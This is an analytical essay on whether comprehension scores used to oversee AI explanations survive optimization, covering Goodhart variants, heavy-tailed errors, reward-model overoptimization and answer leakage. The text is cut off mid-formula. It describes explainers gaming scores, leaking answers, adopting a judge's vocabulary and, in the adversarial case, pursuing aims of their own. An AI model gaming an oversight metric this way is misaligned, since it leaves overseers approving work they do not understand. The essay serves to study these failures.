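# Whether any comprehension metric can withstand optimization by a more capable explainer

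## What a comprehension score measures and what optimizing it means

A comprehension score is a number meant to measure how well a reader has understood an explanation, based on what the reader says or does afterwards. School exams produce such scores, as do experiments in which people read a program's account of its own output and then try to predict what the program will do next. More depends on these scores in AI safety, because AI systems now make and justify recommendations that the people responsible cannot fully check. Testing those people after the explanation is one way to find out whether they know what they are approving.

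A comprehension score may become less reliable when developers use it to train or choose the system that writes the explanations. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it. Exam coaching, which can raise scores without improving understanding, is a familiar example. An AI system that knows more than its readers could coach them for a test far better than any human could, and it is an open question whether any comprehension score would still measure understanding well after developers had optimized such a system to raise it.

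The question has become practical. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In response, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of research or engineering work and have the people responsible explain it without AI assistance, answering questions as they would in a thesis defence or a design review. The team would need to understand the architecture and implementation thoroughly, be familiar with the key findings, and know as much about the internals of models as the industry as a whole does. A failing grade would halt development of that work, and any release depending on it, until the team fixed the gap in its understanding. Although nobody in this scheme trains a model on the grades, a team whose release depends on an audit has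 good reason to favour whichever AI assistant best prepares it to pass, and that preference is already a mild form of optimization.

### A bridge, an engineer and a test

Suppose a city must decide whether to approve a footbridge design. An AI system reads the drawings and calculations, recommends approval and writes two pages explaining why: the girders can carry more than the expected crowds, the foundations suit the soil, and the deck will not sway uncomfortably. A city engineer reads the explanation. Then, without looking back at it, she answers held-out questions, meaning questions the system did not have when it wrote the explanation, and decides whether to sign. But the design has a flaw. The sway calculation relies on a damping value (a measure of how quickly vibrations die out) measured on a bridge with a heavier deck, and the real deck will move more than the calculation predicts.

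The AI system here is the explainer. It produces explanations, and developers train or select it to make them score well. The engineer is the overseer, who receives the explanation, takes the test and makes the decision. In many experiments a weaker AI model takes her place. Understanding, in the sense that matters for her signature, is true knowledge that bears on the decision and that she can use without the explainer's help. An engineer with a clear, detailed but false picture of the damping does not understand the bridge, even if she can recite that picture well, and neither does one who gives right answers only while the system prompts her. Nobody can observe understanding directly, so the city uses a proxy, the comprehension score it computes from her responses.

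### Kinds of score

The simplest option is to ask the engineer how well she thinks she understands. Such self-ratings depend on what the rater already knows, since a person who has never heard of damping cannot notice that the explanation got it wrong. Ratings of the explanation itself have a related weakness. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compared how plausible people found a model's explanations with how well those explanations let people predict the model's behaviour, and found no correlation. The models it tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but the difference between an explanation that reads well and one that works applies to newer models too.

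A quiz replaces opinion with questions whose answers somebody can mark, such as which load governs the main girder or what happens to the sway if the crowd doubles. If the city takes its answer key from the explainer's own analysis, however, the engineer earns full marks by accepting everything in that analysis, including the wrong damping value, and the quiz measures agreement with the explainer. A trustworthy key needs a source that knows the bridge at least as well as the explainer does, and the city has no such source.

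Simulatability needs no such key. It measures how well an observer, given the explanation, predicts the explained system's outputs, and anyone can check those predictions by running the system. But the obvious version of the test, which asks the engineer to predict the system's verdict on the bridge she has just read about, fails because the explanation already contains that verdict. This is called leakage, which means raising the score by giving the observer the tested answer instead of the knowledge needed to find it.

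Researchers therefore moved to counterfactual simulatability, which is simulatability measured on altered versions of the original input. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, so a reader should infer that it would say the same of penguins. If it does not, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. For the bridge, a reader might be asked whether the system would still recommend approval if the deck were 20% lighter. Chen and colleagues split the measure into precision and generality. Precision is the share of altered questions on which people's inferences match the model's real answers, counting only questions where the explanation supports some inference. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions. An explanation that supports inferences only about near-copies of the original case can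 have perfect precision, but its generality will be low.

Even a precise explanation may add nothing, because an experienced engineer could guess many of the system's verdicts from the drawings alone. The usual correction runs the test with and without the explanation and takes the difference. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define it this way:

*simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation*

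*normalized gain = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)*

If the engineer predicts 70% of the verdicts unaided and 79% after reading the explanation, the gain is 9 points. The normalized gain is 0.30, because she gained 9 of the 30 points she could have gained. A negative value means the explanation made her predictions worse.

The gain in prediction accuracy still depends on who reads the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same explanations to a weaker and a stronger language model and asked each to predict the explained model's answers. The weaker model improved by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger by about 15, largely because the stronger model had less room to improve. On questions with added background facts, it was already right 63% of the time without any explanation,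 compared with 41% for the weaker model. The gain measured with a simulator, a language model that stands in for the human observer in an automated test like this, can therefore be quite different from a human reader's gain. Simulators have become common anyway because human testing is slow, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, went further and turned counterfactual predictions into training data.

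This family of scores differs from understanding as defined above in a deeper way. Simulatability measures how well the engineer can predict the system, but she has to sign for a bridge. If the system approves designs because it uses a bad damping value, an engineer who predicts its verdicts perfectly has learned to reproduce its mistake. Her predictions may still help her notice the mistake if she can tell that the verdict would not change with a lighter deck and realizes that it should. But realizing this takes knowledge of bridges, which the score does not measure.

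Independent performance on a new problem comes closest to the target. The city gives the engineer a different footbridge to check without the AI system and counts the faults she finds. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of this type, which takes the average performance of people who studied the machine's explanations and subtracts that of a comparable group who studied only examples. Both groups work unaided on new cases. Leakage cannot easily produce a positive difference, because the explanation cannot contain answers to problems that nobody had yet posed. This score also takes the most resources to collect, and it arrives late.

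### What happens when people work alone

*When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind with 118 participants. Each participant first discussed strategies for a problem with a language model, then had to implement a solution alone. The model could therefore contribute only through what the participant took from the discussion, unlike in the usual experiment, where human and model finish the task together. Models with better benchmark results tended to produce better outcomes, but the relationship was inconsistent, with significant outliers. Success in the second phase doesn't necessarily show deep understanding, because a participant can remember a good plan and carry it out without knowing why it works.

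Shi and colleagues conclude that transferring knowledge is a distinct capability that needs dedicated optimization. Optimizing it requires choosing a score.

The study by Ai and colleagues gives a reason to choose carefully. They tried to teach people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by picking the test that splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. An automated pipeline learned this strategy as logic programs, which language models turned into plain English. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, graded the results. The researchers reviewed the top-graded quarter by hand and picked explanations from it for the trial. The graders preferred the pipeline's explanations to hand-written templates that had successfully taught people in earlier work.

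Participants then attempted 15 problems alone, about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 had learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 had also read the machine-written explanations and 42 had also read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly in any domain (p = .32, .85 and .41). In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started out strongest, those who read the expert explanations did better on circuits than the examples-only group by about one standard deviation, while the machine-written explanations did not help.

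Groups of this size can miss a modest benefit, the subgroup result needs replication, and the models (including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) are well behind current ones. The trial also had no group reading low-graded machine explanations, so we can't know from it whether picking by grade did harm. It does show that a high grade from a model did not predict learning. For one of the three tasks, the human reviewers found a critical error in other explanations that the graders had scored highly. Without the reviewers, such an explanation would have passed on its grade alone.

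### Optimization pressure

The simplest way to optimize an explainer is best-of-n, which means picking the highest-scoring text from a batch. The explainer writes, say, 16 explanations of the footbridge recommendation, and the engineer receives the one with the best score. She cannot take the test 16 times herself, because she would remember the earlier drafts, so in practice a simulator or a model trained to predict her score grades them. The explainer does not change, and its drafts all come from the base distribution, the explanations it would produce before any optimization for the score. Selection only changes how likely each one is to be delivered. If the explainer writes a particular kind of misleading explanation once in a million drafts, best-of-16 delivers one at most 16 times in a million.

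Reinforcement learning changes the explainer itself. The explainer writes explanations and receives scores, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring explanations more likely. After many rounds, it may routinely produce texts that were once extremely rare. To limit this, developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base distribution. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the ideal solution to the penalized problem multiplies the base probability of each explanation by *e* raised to the power λ × score and then rescales. The explainer barely changes when λ is small, but concentrates on the highest-scoring explanations as λ grows.

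Optimization pressure is how far training or selection moves the explainer from its base distribution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) expresses it as a divergence budget K, which applies to both methods. For best-of-n selection, when no two drafts tie, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for a thousand. Selection alone therefore soon needs a very large number of drafts to increase the divergence further, while a training run can go much further without writing a thousand drafts for every question.

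Khalaf and colleagues compare the danger to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the prize. The highest-scoring explanation is likewise apt to be one whose score overstates its quality, and more so as the number of drafts grows. This overestimate alone doesn't determine whether true quality rises or falls. For best-of-n and some related methods, they prove that as optimization pressure increases, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Experimenters often see it rise and then fall when they optimize language models against an imperfect stand-in for human preferences. Which pattern occurs depends on the comprehension score and the explainer.

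### Three ways to be more capable

An explainer can be "more capable" than its overseer in several ways, and an advantage in one doesn't guarantee an advantage in the others. Here, "capability gap" covers the explainer's lead in knowledge, in search and in predicting the overseer's responses.

Experiments differ in the advantage they give debaters over the judge. Many studies of AI debate, where two models argue before a weaker judge, give the debaters a text that the judge cannot see, so their advantage is mainly informational. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead pair debaters and judges by general strength on benchmarks, reasoning that this also captures abilities such as persuasion. Results from one setting may not carry over to the other, because an explainer who only has a document the engineer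 lacks is a much weaker adversary than one who can also tell which sentence will stop her from asking for it.

Knowing more can even make explaining harder. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explanation as a search through the explainer's concepts for one that the listener shares and that can be linked, step by step, to the new idea. If the explainer has N concepts, shares k of them with the listener and tries them in no informed order, the expected number of attempts is N/(k + 1). With 1,000 concepts, that is 100 attempts if 9 are shared and 10 if 99 are shared. If the explainer learns more concepts but the overlap stays fixed, the search takes longer. Each failure also lowers both parties' estimate of how much they share, so they may rationally give up while a shared concept that would work remains untried, even though both are honest and want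 to succeed. The footbridge system could therefore know exactly why the deck will sway and still fail to explain it.

The second advantage, searching more explanations, repairs that failure. A system that can draft and discard thousands of explanations is more likely to find one that connects with what the engineer knows. But it is equally likely to find one that happens to suit the test, because a larger search strengthens whatever the score selects for.

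Prediction makes the search efficient, because an explainer that can foresee the engineer's answers doesn't need to test its drafts on her. It is uncertain how well current systems can predict a particular person's answers. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), language models tried to reproduce individual evaluators' judgments from examples of their past ones. The models comfortably beat chance, but they did not significantly beat always guessing each person's most frequent answer. They included DeepSeek R1, an older model, so the result is weak evidence about present systems. An explainer optimizing an average score over many overseers also only has to predict people in general.

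### How a score can fail, and what would count as an answer

The classification of failures that most of this literature uses began with Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. He proposed four mechanisms in a 2017 post and, as MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced, David Manheim then helped him write them up at greater length. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish them as follows, here with comprehension scores in place of their general "metric":

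- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score, so the winning explanation conveys less than its score suggests.
- Extremal Goodhart: hard selection reaches explanations unlike those on which anyone checked the score, where its old relation to understanding may no longer hold.
- Causal Goodhart: an intervention raises the score by a route that does not pass through understanding, as leakage does.
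- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with aims of its own, knowing how the overseer will use the score, arranges for high scores to serve those aims.

Several of these can operate at once. For example, an explainer with its own reasons for getting the footbridge approved could exploit noise in the quiz, unusual phrasings and leaked answers.

The question of whether a comprehension score can withstand optimization has three possible answers, which are easy to confuse. C(e) is the engineer's score after explanation e, and U(e) is her real understanding, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

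One possibility is a guaranteed limit on error. The worst-case error, ε, is the largest difference between C(e) and U(e) over all explanations the explainer could give. The highest-scoring explanation produces understanding of at least its score minus ε. Its score is at least as high as that of the truly best explanation, whose score is within ε of the understanding it produces. The city therefore loses at most 2ε of understanding by trusting the score, however clever the explainer. With ε = 0.05, that is at most a tenth of the scale. This condition is hard to meet because the limit has to hold for the strangest and most manipulative text the system could write as well as for typical text.

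A score may instead be valid only under limited optimization. In this case, C and U agree closely on explanations that the base distribution makes likely but disagree on some texts that it makes very unlikely. Best-of-16 may then be safe even if a long training run would be disastrous, and the city would need to know roughly how much optimization is safe for that explainer and that test.

The remaining answer is that the metric fails outright. Under the optimization pressure developers would apply in practice, the score keeps rising while understanding stalls or declines, and the engineer approves a bridge that sways despite scoring very well on comprehension.

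## Noisy scores and unusual explanations: regressional and extremal Goodhart

Every test has some noise in it. The city engineer may misread a question about the footbridge, guess an answer correctly, or happen to remember a lecture on the very topic the examiner picked. Suppose these accidents raise her score as often as they lower it and have nothing to do with how good the explanation was. Each explanation then gets the score

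*M = U + e*

where M is the comprehension score, U is the understanding the explanation really produces, and e is the error in the score. (The letter e now stands for an error and no longer for an explanation.) Averaged over all explanations, the errors cancel, but among the winners of a selection they don't.

### How much understanding comes with a high score

Let U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_U², and let e follow an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_e². Suppose a draft has scored m. For its true understanding to be u, the error must have been exactly m − u, so the probability density of u is proportional to

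*exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ_U²) × exp(−(m − u)² / 2σ_e²)*

The first factor is large when u is ordinary and the second when the error is small. Their product is again a normal curve in u, so its mean is at its peak, where (u − μ)/σ_U² = (m − u)/σ_e². Solving for u gives

*E[U | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) × σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_e²)*

An extra point of score therefore corresponds to only a fraction of a point of understanding, and that fraction is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from understanding.

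Suppose μ = 0 and both variances are 1, so scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The explainer writes 100 explanations of the footbridge recommendation, and the city uses the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 independent normal draws is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.5. On average, half of that is error and the other half, about 1.8, is understanding. If the city could have selected on understanding itself, it would have got about 2.5.

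An understanding of 1.8 is still far better than the 0 of a random draft, and selecting from more drafts raises it further. With 10,000 drafts, the winning score is about 5.4 and the understanding is about 2.7. In this example, selecting by score always captures 71% of the gain from perfect selection, however many drafts there are. The amount by which the score overstates understanding also grows, from 1.8 to 2.7. A city that took the 5.4 at face value would badly overrate its engineer's understanding, but it would still have been right to give her that explanation.

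This is regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, suggests it is the easiest of the four forms to handle, since Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. A city that knows both variances can use the formula to discount the score. If every draft's score is equally noisy, the discount corrects the expectation but doesn't change the ranking.

Unequal noise is more troublesome. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes ten actions, five worth $10 with an estimation error of about $2, and five worth −$20 with an error of about $100. Whoever picks the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five roughly nine times in ten. Discounting each estimate for its noise would avoid this, but only if the chooser knows how noisy each estimate is. In a large enough search, some options will look excellent because somebody underestimated the noise in the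 estimates.

### When the error has the heavier tail

These results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. A very high score is therefore much more likely to combine good understanding with a moderately lucky error than to come from luck alone. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* contrasts this with heavy-tailed errors, where the larger an error already is, the more likely it is to be at least one step larger. If understanding has a lighter tail than the error, an enormous score most likely comes from ordinary understanding and one enormous error.

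Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a precise version. They model optimization as keeping only the cases whose score exceeds a threshold t, and then raise t. Strong selection gains nothing if the following conditions hold:

- U and e are independent.
- U has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential: if e₁ and e₂ are two independent errors, Pr(e₁ + e₂ > x) / Pr(e₁ > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, a large sum almost always comes from one large error.
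- The tail of U is lighter by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, t^p × Pr(U > t) / Pr(e > t) approaches 0.

Average understanding among the survivors then returns to E[U], the value for a random draft. If Pr(e > t + 1) / Pr(e > t) instead approaches 0, as it does for normal errors, average understanding grows without limit, provided that U is independent of the error and has a finite mean and no upper bound.

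Understanding does have an upper bound when it is measured from 0 to 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, cover that case, taking U as uniform between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, average understanding among the selected drafts rises with the threshold until the threshold reaches 1, then stays flat. Above 1, every draft that passes needs some positive error, and the chance of a given amount of further error doesn't depend on how much a draft already has, so raising the threshold no longer favours the better drafts. By their formula, understanding levels off at about 0.90 when the average error is 0.1, and at only 0.58 when it is 1.

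Power-law errors, whose probability shrinks by a fixed factor each time their size doubles, do worse. As the threshold rises, understanding increases, peaks and falls back to 0.5, its value without selection. Score and understanding become negatively correlated among the top drafts. A draft that teaches less needs a bigger error to pass the threshold, and a large power-law error tends to exceed the size needed by an amount proportional to that size, so the drafts that teach least tend to score highest.

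El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw from this a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors have such tails. If score and understanding have a correlation of 0.99 over all drafts, choosing less than the top 14% may already be counterproductive, and best-of-16 selection picks roughly the top 6%. Choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

As long as error and understanding are independent, however, selection can't leave the engineer worse off on average than a random draft would. Doing worse than random requires errors that depend on understanding. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and classify the outcomes by what happens as the threshold rises:

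| Outcome | Correlation of score and understanding among top scores | Average understanding among top scores |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Approaches its minimum |

The example with 100 drafts is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that it stays benign when normal errors correlate with understanding, provided understanding varies more than the error does. Independent power-law errors count as weak in this scheme, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called them strong because of the negative correlation. For the strong form, the 2025 paper constructs a case in which errors tend to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selection then drives the goal towards zero, and it does this faster when the error's tail is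 lighter, which reverses the usual ordering. To judge how much danger it is in, the city therefore needs to know which explanations attract the large errors as well as how heavy the tail is.

Even normally distributed errors can be harmful if their spread varies. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that when the spread depends on true quality, the winner's quality tends towards the level with the greatest spread as the batch grows. If poor candidates have the noisiest scores, best-of-n eventually does worse than random selection. In one simulated case where heavy selection backfired, the score still ranked candidates with an accuracy of 0.83, so good accuracy on ordinary pairs does not rule out this failure.

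Comprehension tests could easily have noise of this kind. An engineer who understands the sway calculation will give much the same answers on any day, but one who half understands it will guess, so her score will vary with luck.

### A quiz marked from 0 to 1

Quiz scores are bounded. If both M and U lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot have a heavy tail in the mathematical sense. This doesn't rule out every bad case, but it helps with one kind of optimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed, some explainers attain an arbitrarily high average score while their divergence from the base distribution is almost zero. These explainers very occasionally produce a text with an extremely high score, so a penalty on divergence hardly restrains them. When scores are at most 1, a text that appears one time in a thousand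 can add no more than 0.001 to the average.

Best-of-n selection was less exposed to that danger anyway, since it can make a rare text at most n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure for a broad class of scores, including some with heavy tails. But bounding the scale doesn't help best-of-n. As Gui and colleagues point out, best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the drafts, so squeezing an unbounded score into the range from 0 to 1 leaves the same draft on top.

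Bounds also break the independence between error and U that the reassuring results need, because worse explanations have more room to be overrated. With a maximum score of 1, an explanation with U = 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 from error, while one with U = 0.2 can gain up to 0.8.

On a bounded scale, the effect of selecting for top marks depends on which drafts earn them. Let U be the probability that the engineer correctly answers a question about the bridge. Suppose one draft in 100 explains it properly and gives her U = 0.95, while the other 99 are mediocre and give her U = 0.6. On a three-question quiz, she gets full marks 86% of the time after a proper explanation and 22% of the time after a mediocre one. Because mediocre drafts are so common, they account for 96% of all perfect scores. A draft picked for its full marks therefore yields average understanding of 0.61, against 0.60 for a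 random draft. With twenty questions, she gets full marks 36% of the time after a proper explanation and 0.004% of the time after a mediocre one. Proper explanations then account for 99% of perfect scores, and selection raises average understanding to almost 0.95.

Luck on separate questions therefore has a very light tail, and a longer quiz makes it lighter. Errors common to all the questions don't average out. Suppose that in every 200 drafts, one mediocre draft is replaced by a text whose wording lets the engineer pick every right option but leaves her with U = 0.2. On the twenty-question quiz, 58% of the perfect scores come from such texts, and selecting for full marks yields average understanding of 0.51, which is worse than choosing a draft at random. Doubling the quiz to forty questions raises their share to 80%, because more questions give an engineer who understands the bridge more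 chances to make a mistake. If the city had validated its quiz on 100 randomly chosen drafts, it would have had a 61% chance of seeing none of these texts.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of that last point. If two scores differ only on the top fraction δ of candidates, the average quality they deliver under best-of-n differs by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the quality range. A defect confined to the top ten-thousandth can therefore lower average quality by at most 0.16% of the range with 16 drafts, but by up to 63% with 10,000. Small samples will not reveal such a defect, even though it could be decisive under heavy selection.

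*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes the tail of a bounded score by taking the share of drafts that score within a distance u of full marks to be roughly u^(1/κ). The tail is called heavy when κ is large. At κ = 4, 56% of drafts score above 0.9, and at κ = 1/4 only one in 10,000 does. The paper's analysis favours picking the top-scoring draft when high scores are rare and more caution when they are common. An easy quiz that most drafts pass would be heavy-tailed in this sense. The city can estimate κ from the scores alone, so κ doesn't show whether high scores reflect true understanding.

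A bounded quiz may also be unsafe because the goal can have a long tail even when the measure doesn't. El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that the gap between the two then has a long tail as well. Suppose the city cares about the consequences of the engineer's decision. The quiz score can't exceed 1, but the harm from approving a dangerous bridge has no such limit. They offer this as an informal warning, because the goal and the error would not be independent here and their theorems would not apply.

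### Explanations unlike any that were checked

The relation between score and understanding stays fixed in regressional Goodhart, where selecting for high scores also selects for noise. In extremal Goodhart, the relation changes because the optimized explanation lies outside the range on which anyone validated the score. *Embedded Agency* compares this difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal form harder to anticipate because the relation can change sharply.

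Suppose the city checked its quiz on 200 explanations of one to three pages and found that those with more worked cases led to both higher scores and better independent work on new bridges. An explainer optimized for the score then delivers forty pages of worked cases. The engineer answers each question by recalling the most similar case and scores very well. We don't know whether she could spot a wrong damping value, because nobody has tested an engineer taught this way. The discount formula doesn't help, because its variances come from ordinary explanations.

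Existing measures of explanation quality already have this weakness. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examined explanations that highlight the words responsible for a model's prediction. One standard measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. If a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, the score is 0.3.

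But the leftover fragments look nothing like real reviews. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognize them and made the model report almost no confidence on them. On film reviews, this raised the score for one highlighting method from 0.18 to 0.89, even though the highlighted words and the model's predictions on real reviews stayed the same. Even the score for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65. The researchers built this trick on purpose, so it doesn't prove that ordinary training would produce the same behaviour, but it shows that we can learn very little about explanations from the score once a model's behaviour on those fragments is free to vary.

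### The measured rise and fall

The best-known measurements of these effects come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They cover general answer quality, not comprehension, and the GPT-3 models are long out of date, but later work still builds on the study's design. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimize a language model against its predictions. Checking the results with people is expensive, so the three OpenAI researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used 100,000 of its comparisons to train and validate smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized answers against the proxies by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning.

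The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

*best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)*

*reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)*

The coefficient α measures the initial benefit of optimization, and β measures the damage that accumulates. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell.

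Gao and colleagues derive the same discount formula as above for normal errors and note that it implies the gold score could never fall if regressional Goodhart were the only mechanism. They attribute the gap between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart, and most of the gold score's decline to extremal Goodhart, as answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and that the fitted laws may not hold for systems that can.

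Kwa and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that the errors have heavy tails. They had a 7-billion-parameter reward model score 16,000 texts from a chat model and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. Heavy tails in the error would usually show up in the score as well. They therefore conclude that the decline more likely comes from dependence between error and quality, meaning that the features that win undeserved reward also make answers worse. That fits the extremal reading. They concede that a better search might find heavy tails and that OpenAI's reward models may have had them.

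Work since 2025 suggests that the rise and fall may not be the usual pattern. It is one of four courses that Khalaf and colleagues proved possible. Gui and colleagues looked for it in 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 candidate answers per question. They found few cases in which a larger batch made the chosen answer worse, and all of them involved writing code. But batches of 32 are small, and Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the largest batch tested.

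In a separate experiment with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models produced a clear decline in correctness when it was given the question and answer together. When one of them was given only the answers, correctness peaked at batches of 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. The decline almost disappeared when the researchers kept the usual format but masked the question. This suggests that the unfamiliar format contributed more to the decline than the missing information did, as extremal Goodhart would predict.

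*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) did observe the rise and fall on school-level mathematics problems with several reward models, but it disappeared when the selection rule penalized answers unfamiliar to the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines for methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It also reports that collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model slows the decline, though each round helps less than the last.

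Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how the achievable gain depends on the data used to train the proxy. Their theory and experiments both indicate that the gain grows with the square root of whichever is smaller, the divergence budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that law held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. If comprehension scores behave similarly, a city that has validated its quiz on a few hundred explanations can use only a limited amount of optimization, and that limit would rise slowly even with far more validation.

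### What a more capable explainer changes

A more capable explainer can search more, which strengthens both mechanisms. In the normal model, the overstatement grows with the number of drafts, and rare defects become more likely to appear. A system that can use more styles, analogies and formats can also depart further from anything the city has checked. The limits that Aouad and colleagues found don't grow with the explainer's ability. Past a certain point, more search brings no further real gain, but the score can keep rising.

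Greater capability can also mean simply writing better explanations, which has a different effect. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started from better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Two model sizes are weak evidence, but the result agrees with the formula for normal errors. If nearly all of an explainer's drafts are good, they differ little in real understanding, so the differences in their scores are mostly noise. When the standard deviation of U is 0.5 instead of 1 and the noise stays the same, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts gains about 0.6 in understanding, compared with 1.8 in the earlier example. The engineer may still be better off, because every draft started from a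 higher level, but the score is less useful for choosing among them.

All of this can happen even if the explainer doesn't want to mislead anyone. Arbital's article argues that a system that neutrally seeks high values of a flawed measure will tend to land where the measure errs upward, because the error raises the values there. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that the optimizer doesn't need to represent the flaw, since keeping whatever scores well is enough. He cites a production system in which an automatic process revised a language model's instructions. One revision raised an AI judge's acceptance rate for the model's written rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the model's precision in identifying defects had not changed.

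## Raising the score without causing understanding: causal Goodhart

Leakage is the plainest example of causal Goodhart, and it can raise a score even if the test contains no noise. If the engineer has already read in the explanation that the crowd load governs the footbridge's main girder, she will correctly answer a question about which load governs, whether or not she could have worked it out. A longer quiz of the same kind won't reveal this.

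The engineer may answer correctly for at least four reasons. She may have understood the bridge from the explanation, the explanation may have leaked the answer, or she may have known it already. The test may also contain a cue, for instance if the correct option is usually the most detailed one and she has learned from the explanation to prefer detail. Prior knowledge is real understanding, but the explanation didn't produce it, so it shouldn't count in the explainer's favour. Leaked answers and cues don't help her judge anything the test didn't cover.

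Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, draw a similar diagram for simulatability. An observer can predict correctly from the input alone, from an explanation that restates the output, or from whatever else the explanation conveys about the case. They want a score to measure only the effect of the third.

These causes are hard to separate in ordinary explanations. A writer who explains a bridge well usually states the conclusions too, so scores correlate strongly with understanding in a validation study, but the correlation doesn't show which cause raised the scores. Optimization can strengthen one cause without the others, and it favours whichever raises the score most easily. For example, an explainer can state an answer in one sentence but may need an hour to teach somebody to derive it.

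### Rewarding a tutor for its student's success

Tutoring experiments show this most clearly, because a tutor is supposed to teach its student to work alone but can always give away the answer instead. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor another language model on math problems that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time unaided. After a dialogue of up to 16 messages, the student attempted the same problem several times with the whole dialogue in view. The tutor's reward was based mainly on the student's success rate in these attempts.

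A judge model also read each dialogue. It checked twice for leaked answers and twice for helpfulness, and a single unfavourable verdict cost the tutor a penalty w:

*reward = success rate, if every verdict is favourable*

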